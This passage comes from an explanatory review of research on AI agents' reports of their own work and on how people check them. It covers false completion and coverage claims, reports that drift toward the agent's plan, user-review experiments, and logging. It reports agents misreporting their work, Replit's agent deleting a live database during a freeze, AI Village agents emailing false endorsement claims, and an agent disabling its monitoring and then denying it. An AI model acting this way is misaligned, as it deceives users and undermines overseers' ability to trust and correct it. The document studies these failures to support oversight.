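The 91.49% figure is partly a result of how Tang and colleagues found their cases. They counted a breakdown only if the developer had objected or corrected the agent, so mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained would usually be missing from the data. A user therefore can't conclude that agents almost never correct themselves. But when an agent missed its own mistake, the repair generally depended on a developer who was still paying attention.

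In most breakdowns (90.50%), developers lost only effort and trust, and just 11 breakdowns caused damage that was hard to reverse. Developers were catching mistakes before they spread, so Tang and colleagues warn against treating these figures as evidence that agents are safe. They doubt this protection will last as people delegate longer jobs and watch less of the work.

### False reports that nobody noticed

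These figures include a false report only if a developer discovered it and mentioned it in the conversation. They miss reports that developers wrongly believed and errors that developers fixed without saying so. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and expect it to be larger for small coding errors, which people often repair without comment, than for ignored instructions, which people readily object to.

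This unevenness could make the true share of inaccurate reports higher or lower than 22.58%. Let *s* be the fraction of breakdowns with a false report that developers object to, and *t* the same fraction for all other breakdowns. The true share of breakdowns that involve a false report is then

(0.2258/*s*) / (0.2258/*s* + 0.7742/*t*).

If developers object to false reports half as often as to other breakdowns, the true share is about 37%. If they object twice as often, it is about 13%. The higher figure seems more plausible, because a developer can often see at once that an agent has ignored an instruction but must test the work to learn that a claim of success is false.

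Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how many failures go unmentioned in ordinary chats. They used a language model to classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it identified a failure in 62,557. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% of the failures were fully visible, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

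Many of these conversations contained only one message from the user, so the user had no later chance to object. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer a sample of the old requests. The newer models failed less often, and most of their failures were still invisible, but this test used only single requests.

Programmers who delegate work to an agent get more warning of errors than the users in those chats, because faulty code often fails when it runs. Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or pushed back against it in half of their prompts. But agents rarely signalled uncertainty, and users typically caught errors only by inspecting the output.

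Researchers can partly avoid the blind spot by reviewing sessions whether or not the user objected. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis in which Transluce found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. That figure excludes milder cases, and reviewers can still miss falsehoods that a session's record does not reveal.

Some kinds of false claim are also more likely to be discovered than others. If an agent falsely reports that a feature works, somebody will probably find out as soon as they use it. But if the contracts agent leaves nine files unopened and reports reading all 40, no error message appears. Records built from users' objections will therefore contain many false outcome claims and relatively few false coverage claims, even if agents make both equally often.

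### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final messages directly with the logs, so they did not need developers to object. They used 5,851 SWE-chat sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

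omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions).

Omission averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions where it could be calculated, so reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of a session's actions. In the median session, the report mentioned only about 5%. The average was higher because some short sessions had fairly complete reports.

These figures overstate how much the reports leave out, because the method matches each claim to at most one action. Suppose the contracts agent opened all 40 files and reported, "I read all 40 contracts." The claim would be true, but the method would count it as mentioning only one of the 40 file openings. A report with four claims about 59 actions can't have an omission rate below 93%, however carefully the agent wrote it, so a high rate mainly indicates that the report is short.

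The second measure, recoverability, is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model each report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, editing or running a command. They told it not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken. They then compared the number of actions of each type with the log:

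recoverability = 2 × matching actions ÷ (actions the model listed + actions in the log).

A score of 1 means the two lists have the same number of actions of every type. The average was 0.20 and the median was 0.14. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe the average as recovering about a fifth of the log. A reader could not learn from even a perfect score which files the agent had opened or what it had found in them.

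Recoverability does not measure truth either. Suppose a reader of the contracts report infers 40 file openings and three emails. If the agent did all of that and also listed the folder, the score is 2 × 43 ÷ (43 + 44), or 0.99. If it listed the folder and sent the emails but opened only 31 files, the score is still 2 × 34 ÷ (43 + 35), or 0.87. An honest report that mentioned only the missing clauses and the emails would score far lower than this false one.

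Reports were about equally sparse whether or not the session had gone well. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, and recoverability was almost unrelated to how far the agent had departed from its plan. A developer therefore had little reason to suspect a problem just because a report was brief.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

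Agents often departed from their plans, abandoning an average of 28% of the planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether the reports described what the agents had done or what they had intended to do. They reduced each session's plan, log and report to sequences of action types. They then took the share of the report's steps that appeared in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the same order in the log. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan.

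Suppose an agent plans to read some code, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the code twice but never runs the tests, and then reports, "I read the code, fixed it and ran the tests." All three reported steps match the plan, but only two match the log, so the difference between the two shares is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median result was zero and 38.7% of results were positive, meaning the report was closer to the plan than to the log. Reports were therefore not generally closer to the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. The rank correlation was 0.55, where 0 means no consistent relationship and 1 means the two always rise together. In the sessions with the largest departures, reports were typically closer to the plan than to the log.

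The formula itself produces part of this pattern. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan must also appear in the log, so the result can't be positive. As the agent drops more steps, the highest possible result rises. Some correlation would therefore appear even if agents did not favour their plans when writing reports. But the formula does not force any result to be positive, so the results for the largest departures are still evidence of drift.

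Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not conclude that the agents intended to mislead anyone or that the outcomes they reported were wrong. They leave open whether the drift comes from training, from a habit of building summaries around the plan, or from something else. The drift resembles reading from the shopping list in Anscombe's example, which states what the shopper plans to buy, instead of the detective's record of what he actually buys.

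A user who knows that an agent departed from its plan therefore has reason to doubt any part of the report that closely repeats that plan. If the contracts agent planned to open each file but switched to a keyword search partway through, the user should check the claim "I read all 40 contracts" before relying on it, even when the rest of the report looks accurate.

### Why the automated claim checker failed

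Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first used simple rules to check whether the logs supported each claim. For example, if a claim named a file, the rule was to check the log for an action on that file. A language model judged the claims that the rules could not classify. In the combined results, 35.3% of claims lacked support.

To test the model, a human coder then checked 99 of the claims it had judged. The coder decided whether any action in the log supported each claim, without seeing the model's verdicts.

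| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 66 claims and the human accepted 36. They agreed on 55 of the 99, but two judges who accept claims at those rates would agree on about 45 by chance alone. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

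(0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) ≈ 0.185.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.185 is very low. In most of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the human had rejected.

A checker has to catch claims for which the log contains related activity but not the claimed action, as happened with three of the rejected claims. The agent that reported "All tests pass" had only searched through test files. Another agent claimed to have pushed its changes to a shared server, but its log ended with a command that only displays the status of the files. A third claimed to have created a pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to a project, but it had only looked at existing records.

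Other reports gave exact counts, such as 39 modified files or 62 new tests, that nothing in the session could confirm. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think that in both kinds of case the agent may well have believed it had reached the state it described.

The researchers draw no conclusion from the 35.3% figure because the checker failed. They regard it as a lower bound, since the checking model accepted too many of the agents' claims. The human coder rejected 64% of the claims in a sample, but the sample contained only claims that the simple rules could not classify, so it did not represent reports as a whole. The study therefore provides no reliable estimate of how often everyday reports contain false claims.

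The failure affects the measure of omission less. The model also matched some claims to actions there, but a wrongly accepted match would make a report seem to omit less than it did. The measure of recoverability did not use the checker. The comparison with plans relied instead on a model to extract the planned actions, and that step passed its own manual check.

Anyone who wants a second model to check an agent's report against its log should therefore test that model first. Otherwise, they might have no better reason to trust the second model than to trust the agent.

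### Three cases and the records that exposed them

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes. The agent admitted to running unauthorised commands and told Lemkin that it had destroyed months of work and that he could not restore an earlier version of the database.

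Lemkin seems to have believed this, as The Stack noted, although Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. The guide was a reason to doubt the agent, but it did not prove that this database was recoverable. Lemkin proved that by trying the feature, and he reported in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work."

The agent correctly reported the deletion but was wrong about whether it was permanent. An admission of one fact does not support every other statement made with it, even though it's easy to trust someone who admits a serious mistake. A log could have confirmed that the agent ran the deletion command, but somebody had to attempt a rollback to find out whether a usable copy survived.

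The AI Village is a long-running project in which several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that when the goal was to reduce global poverty, Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking people's eligibility for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered, and it rejected the tool in two separate replies.

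Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool. They repeated and embellished this claim in dozens of emails. Opus 4.1 eventually claimed that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, although it had received one of the rejections and recorded it in its notes. Those notes also contained Sonnet's claim. Other charities could not see Heifer's replies, which contradicted the emails.

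Over two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, some to charities and others to journalists about a game. Most of the emails contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. In another Village task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent promotional emails and set up web pages for its online store. A fan wrote to point out that none of this had happened.

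According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a monitoring safeguard and then falsely denied this to its user.

These cases became known because somebody found the error and publicised it, so they don't show how often such errors happen. They do show that users need different records to check different claims. Heifer's replies could disprove the claim that it had endorsed the tool, but only restoring the database could settle whether Lemkin's data was recoverable.

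### Why everyday and laboratory rates differ

The 22.58% from everyday sessions and the 80.4% of incomplete reviews with misleading reports in OverclaimBench measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that agents are much more honest in ordinary use. The other figures from everyday sessions also measure different things.

| Source | What the figure counts | Out of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
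| Tang and colleagues | Breakdowns with an inaccurate report | Breakdowns that developers noticed | 22.58% |
| Transluce, cited by Baumann and colleagues | Sessions with severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions the report does not mention | Logged actions, averaged over sessions | 90.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | File reviews left incomplete | 80.4% |

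To convert the everyday figure into the laboratory one, we would need to know how many sessions ended with the agent leaving work unfinished, and in what share of those it admitted this. We can't get either number from Tang and colleagues' data. If an agent reports truthfully that nine contracts remain, the user has no false report to object to, so the agent's admission may never appear in the data.

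OverclaimBench consists of long, demanding file reviews, whereas everyday sessions include many small requests, such as explaining a piece of code. The sessions in Tang and colleagues' study also ended in April 2026, so most involved older models than those in OverclaimBench.

Despite these differences, both kinds of evidence show agents saying a task was complete without having done the work or checked the result. This happened in everyday sessions, where no researcher had broken a tool or added pressure, so artificial tests can't be the only cause. The laboratory logs also show that agents make false claims about how much they covered, which complaints from everyday users are likely to miss.

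In both, a report's appearance is also a poor guide to the work behind it. In OverclaimBench, agents claimed a full review about as often after very shallow reading as after nearly complete reading. In everyday sessions, reports left out almost as much when the code needed no later correction as when it did.

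## Studies of whether users notice a wrong report

Users' complaints include only the errors that somebody noticed. To count the errors people miss, researchers need tasks with known answers. They can then watch people review an agent's work and see which mistakes go unnoticed. Two groups published studies of this kind in 2026, one using a web-browsing agent and the other a coding agent.

### Reviewing a web agent

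Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser. The screen shows the agent's plan, a written description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The researchers call all of this the trace. The screenshots come from the browser, but the agent writes the descriptions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

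In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The one failure in the pizza task involved a false report. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the agent wrote that the cart contained three items. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

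The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residency affects the price. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

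An answer such as "you will save $200" looks equally complete whether the agent found the ticket price or guessed it. To catch a wrong guess, a user has to wonder where the price came from.

### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers tested three ways of summarizing it. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary justified the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, and marked which requirements the agent had met. Participants looked at finished runs and judged whether each answer was correct.

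| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, so only three judgements separate each design from the next. Each design was also tested on its own tasks, and the specification's errors may have been easier to find. The ranking is a reasonable hint for designers but doesn't establish that one summary is better than another.

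### Why a reasonable process misled people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, their most common explanation was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

An outline of the agent's process can reveal that a step is missing. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. An outline is much less likely to reveal that the agent carried out a step badly, because an agent that misreads a price visits the same website and does the same calculation as one that reads it correctly. A reasonable outline is therefore nearly as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one, so it should barely change how much the reader trusts the answer.

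The contracts agent's outline would be "list the folder, open the contracts, look for the clause, email the suppliers". A careful person would do the job that way, and the outline would fit a run that stopped after 31 files just as well as one that covered all 40.

The mere presence of evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed the information they would have used themselves. Several did not look at every screenshot supporting a claim, and some believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something important. The specification had one clear advantage here because it showed what the agent had looked for and failed to find. A participant who ranked it first thought the other two summaries conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

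### A faster review that caught no more errors

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the original trace for four and the new display for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web freely.

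| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The accuracy figures differ by two judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the difference came from two correct answers they rejected when using the original trace.

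The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, participants were noticeably less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the correct ones, and a user could act on that doubt, for instance by checking again before spending money. With the new display, the difference in confidence disappeared.

The display's green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly said it had met still got a tick. The reader then saw the agent's claim again in a form that looked like an independent check.

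Participants also had trouble judging whether the agent had searched widely enough. One was "sort of trusting" that its search was complete, saying, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." The contracts user has the same problem with the agent's claim to have read all 40 contracts.

### Code that passes its checks but is wrong

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct for two tasks. For two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. For the last two, it passed the check but violated a requirement, which made the defect silent. The code had to pass the check before participants could move on, and the instructions warned them that the check covered only basic functionality.

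The researchers recorded participants' prompts, test runs, typing, eye movements and heart rate. After each task, participants rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work and how confident they were that the code met every requirement.

People readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed it, with first-round averages of 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones.

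Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, at least when compared within one person. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they fixed. People also spent much longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 where they missed it), although some of that time must have gone into the repair. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish tasks where the defect was fixed from tasks where it was missed.

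Most of those who missed a defect had done some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got.

| How far the review got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| A check related to the task's particular requirements | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The participant understood what the evidence showed | 30 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 26 |

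Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest loss came near the start, when many people reran an example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for.

A check isn't useful unless its result would be different if the work were wrong. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

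Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so their rates are rough. Frequent users of agents did no better than occasional ones, so practice at delegating may not make people better at reviewing the result.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a single good report could be enough to make a user less careful again.

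### How far the experiments reach

Neither group measured how often people miss errors in general. Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the silent defects, depending on the task, so different tasks would have produced a different average. Half the answers in the last web-agent study were wrong, which is probably not the proportion most users see.

That study had 12 participants, all from one company, so it could also have failed to detect a real improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the new display might help people catch errors. The interval for the time saved on rejected answers includes zero, so that saving might be due to chance. The interval for the increase in confidence in wrong answers runs from almost zero to very large.

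Artificial tasks can bias the results in either direction. Participants in the last web-agent study knew their job was to judge an answer, so they may have checked more carefully than a busy employee would. But they also had nothing to lose by accepting a bad answer. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort.

Both experiments mostly tested whether people notice faulty work. The cart was a rare case of a false statement about the agent's own actions. Neither experiment tested whether a reader would notice that an agent had opened only 31 of 40 files. A false report like that may well be harder to catch than a bug, since nothing visibly fails.

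### Shortcuts in daily work

Interviews show what people do when no researcher has set the task. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, they relied on four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done
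- treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- spot-checking, by running an eye over the results, the agent's reasoning or its summary of changes
- trusting the agent in areas they did not know well

Other evidence raises concerns about each of these. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents in everyday sessions abandoned over a quarter of their planned steps, so a plan is a poor guide to the work. The silent defects in the programming experiment all passed the required check. People who trust the agent in unfamiliar areas check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," about a feature he had shipped in that programming language, which he had not known a month earlier.

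Spot checks are likely to catch widespread errors but often miss rare ones. Suppose the contracts agent wrongly passed one of the 37 contracts it reported as having the clause. A user who carefully reads five of those at random has a 5 in 37 chance (about 14%) of finding the mistake. If the agent had got half of them wrong, five random contracts would almost certainly include at least one mistake. A user who always checks the first few files would never find out that the agent had stopped early.

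Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, not laziness. Their participants also adjusted how much they checked to suit the job. One read and approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Most had generous resources and gave their agents fairly small tasks, so people who delegate longer jobs may face a harder choice.

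Expecting to check an agent's result can also lead people to check its plan less carefully. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that agents write before starting work. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. That is sensible if they do inspect it, but if they judge the result by whether it matches the plan, nobody has properly examined the plan or the result.

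In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), Islam, Sami and colleagues describe software they built for literature reviews, in which researchers collect and summarise the published studies on a question. The software stops at three points until the user confirms the result. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people, mostly researchers and students, rated how far they trusted its summaries "without additional human checking". The average rating was 3.02 out of 5, and 22 people (35%) chose 4 or 5.

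Islam and colleagues warn that this measures an attitude. They did not observe anyone skipping a check, and some respondents may have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the three required approvals. The survey still gives a reason to doubt that a confirmation button ensures a real review, because a user can confirm with one click.

### Having sources, opening them and judging better

Many systems attach links to sources to their answers. Readers may not open the links, and opening them may not improve readers' judgement. People often mistake evidence about access to sources, use of them, or their effect on judgement for evidence about one of the others.

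In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted its answers. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though relevant links raised trust more than random ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

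Participants checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as checking. Of those who saw citations, 58% never checked any. People who checked reported less trust. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that people check when they are already suspicious, but seeing an odd-looking address could also have made them suspicious.

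In a much larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search answers to 4,927 people chosen to represent American adults. Adding reference links increased trust equally whether the links were valid, broken or invented. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, found that random links increased trust less than relevant ones, perhaps because some of their participants looked at the addresses. In both experiments, though, links increased trust even when they did not support the answer.

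People asked to judge an answer's accuracy may still not open its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without telling them to look at the references. The students pointed at or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every system. The rates were highest with ChatGPT, at about 22% for pointing and 12% for clicking. The students' satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

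These rates limit how many errors citations can help readers catch. If readers check the sources of one answer in ten, and check wrong answers no more often than right ones, they would catch only a tenth of the errors even if they spotted every error in the answers they checked. Readers may check some of the worst answers because they look suspicious, but this helps little with errors that look plausible.

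To study judgement, researchers have to make sure that people use the sources. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write short argumentative essays with a chatbot's help and cite at least four sources. They compared four displays: a list that users had to expand, cards that appeared under the mouse pointer, a list below each answer, and a sidebar that placed each source next to the sentence citing it. As the number of citations grew, people with the sidebar scored higher than the others on an automated assessment of critical thinking. The way sources are displayed can therefore matter once people are using them. Because participants had to cite sources, the experiment can't show how many would have opened any by choice.

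The agent may not have opened the cited page either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, opened 9–19% and 16–30% of the links they cited in research reports, depending on the set of questions. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 fetched the full page for under 4% of their links. Search results can also contain text from a page, and the text returned to the Anthropic models was encrypted, so outsiders could not tell how much page text those models had received. Even so, a reader should not assume that the agent read the full page behind a link.

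### Is a user who could have checked justified?

Suppose the contracts user believed the sentence "I read all 40 contracts" without opening the log, which was one click away. An evidentialist would say that only evidence the user has can support the belief. The contents of an unopened log are not part of that evidence, so the belief is no better supported than if there were no log. A reliabilist would say that the user formed the belief by accepting the report unchecked, a process only as reliable as the reports themselves.

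An unread log can still give a user some reason to believe a report if the user knows that colleagues regularly check this agent's reports against such logs and find few errors. The mere presence of a log or link is a much weaker reason, because software can attach one to every report, true or false. Participants who put more trust in answers with random citations were treating those citations as evidence of checks that nobody had made.

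Whether the user ought to have looked is a different question, and the answer depends on the cost. Let *p* be the probability that the report is wrong, *d* the probability that the check would reveal this, and *L* the loss that finding out would prevent. The check is worth making if it costs less than

*p* × *d* × *L*.

If the report has a 20% chance of being wrong, the check would reveal half of such errors, and an error would take five hours to fix, the check is worth up to 30 minutes. That justifies spending two minutes on the log, but not two days reading the contracts. A generic check, for which *d* is close to zero, is hardly worth making.

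This supports Dhanorkar and colleagues' defence of shortcuts where checking takes a lot of effort. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that companies tell users to double-check an agent's work but give them almost no means of doing it well, so saying the user "could have checked" may exaggerate what the user was able to do. Participants in the web-agent studies missed errors even though they had the full trace.

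The excuse is weaker for someone who already had a reason for doubt. In six of the 71 tasks with silent defects, participants relied on the automatic check alone, although the instructions had warned them that passing it did not guarantee correct code. That warning was an undercutting defeater, so a pass could no longer justify the belief that the code met every requirement, however confident they felt.

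In five other tasks, participants also handed in faulty code, although they had run a test that exposed the defect. They did not understand the result, but they had reviewed the code more carefully than those who relied on the automatic check. It is harder to settle whether evidence counts against a person's belief when the person has seen it but misread it.

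## What activity logs and links from claims to evidence can show

Checking a log is worth the effort only if it can expose a false claim, and that depends on what the entries hold.

### What an entry should hold

A useful log entry gives the time of a tool call, the tool, the agent's input, the tool's output, and who recorded the entry.

The input matters because one tool can do many different things. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) mentions an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its tool call had named Ashburn. A log entry that recorded only "search" would match both the agent's report and the actual call.

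Engineers have not settled which inputs a log must keep. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposed rules for agents, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has since adopted the draft. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), the group's current draft requires logs to include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. A log meeting only this requirement could show that the contracts agent sent three emails, but not that it sent them to the right suppliers.

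The output matters because a call can fail, or return two pages of a 14-page file. Who or what keeps the log matters because a log can leave things out. In a case that Zhao constructed for teaching, the agent's own log lists three external emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The gateway's record doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth, since a person may have, but someone reading only the agent's log wouldn't know about that email at all.

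### Checking the contracts report

Suppose the contracts run left the following log. The harness wrote the first 35 entries, and the last two come from the mail server's own log.

| Entry | Time | Tool or event | Input | Output | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05 | List folder | Supplier contracts | 40 file names | Harness |
| 2–26 | 14:02:11–14:07:48 | Open file | Contracts 1–25, one entry each | Full text | Harness |
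| 27 | 14:08:02 | Open file | Contract 26 | Pages 1–2 of 14 | Harness |
| 28–32 | 14:08:15–14:09:20 | Open file | Contracts 27–31, one entry each | Full text | Harness |
| 33 | 14:10:03 | Send email | Supplier 7 | Accepted for sending | Harness |
| 34 | 14:10:09 | Send email | Supplier 12 | Accepted for sending | Harness |
| 35 | 14:10:16 | Save draft | Supplier 26 | Draft saved | Harness |
| 36 | 14:10:21 | Delivery | Message to supplier 7 | Delivered | Mail server |
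| 37 | 14:10:40 | Delivery | Message to supplier 12 | Returned, unknown address | Mail server |

An agent reports, "I read all 40 contracts," but its log shows that it opened 31 files and received only part of one of them. If the log is complete, the claim is false. Before concluding that, the user should check whether a second agent opened the other nine, since its calls may be in a separate log.

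The agent reported that "three lack the clause" without naming them, but the emails and the draft suggest contracts 7, 12 and 26. The user can read the logged text of contracts 7 and 12 to see whether the clause is missing. The agent never received 12 of the 14 pages of contract 26, so the clause could be on any of those. The log also has no text from the nine contracts the agent didn't open. The count of three might be right, but this run doesn't support it.

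**"I emailed those suppliers"** is also false, because the agent sent two emails and saved the third as a draft. One of the two emails bounced, so only one supplier has received anything.

The first and third checks take a minute and require no legal knowledge. But they rely on the log being complete, because both use missing entries as evidence.

Logs are sometimes incomplete even when nobody has interfered with them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, compared harnesses' logs with a second record that they kept outside the harness. In 19 of 28 runs with SWE-agent, a widely used harness, the harness refused tool calls that the model had requested and logged neither the request nor the refusal. Since refused calls open no files, this fault would not make a contract look unread when the agent had read it. Of 365 unaltered logs, 33 would have misled a reader, and nothing in those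 logs revealed the gaps. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

How complete a log must be depends on the claim being checked. Zhao discusses claims such as "a person approves every external email". One unapproved email contradicts that claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the records include every email, because nothing in the records would reveal that one was missing. An incomplete log can still support "I read all 40 contracts", because the folder shows which 40 files the agent had to open. A genuine entry for each file would show that the agent opened them all, even if the log had lost other actions. A missing entry would contradict the claim only if the log were complete. If the agent also claimed "I contacted nobody else", the user would need a record of every outgoing message, preferably one that the agent and its harness did not write.

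### What led to a conclusion and what supports it

A log lists events in order, but a reader also wants to know how they are connected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes two kinds of connection.

*Execution provenance* represents a run as a network of items (such as files, tool outputs and claims) and events (such as tool calls and reasoning steps). Labelled links record, for example, that a call used a file, that it generated an output, or that one step triggered another. *Evidence tracing* is a narrower view of the same network. It keeps only the links that record whether one item supports, contradicts or invalidates another, or was the source of its content.

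Suppose the agent read two pages of contract 26, then searched the web and read in an article that short supply agreements often have no termination clause. It stopped reading the contract and put it on its list. The article led the agent to conclude that contract 26 has no termination clause, but it is not evidence of what this contract contains. A complete history of the run would include the article but would not show that the conclusion had any support.

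Evidence can also support a claim without having influenced it. If contract 5 has a termination clause on page 3, that page supports the claim that the clause exists, even if the agent had already concluded this from the file name. Someone who saw only the claim and the supporting page could not tell how the agent reached its conclusion. Wang and colleagues point out that quite different runs can leave the same support links.

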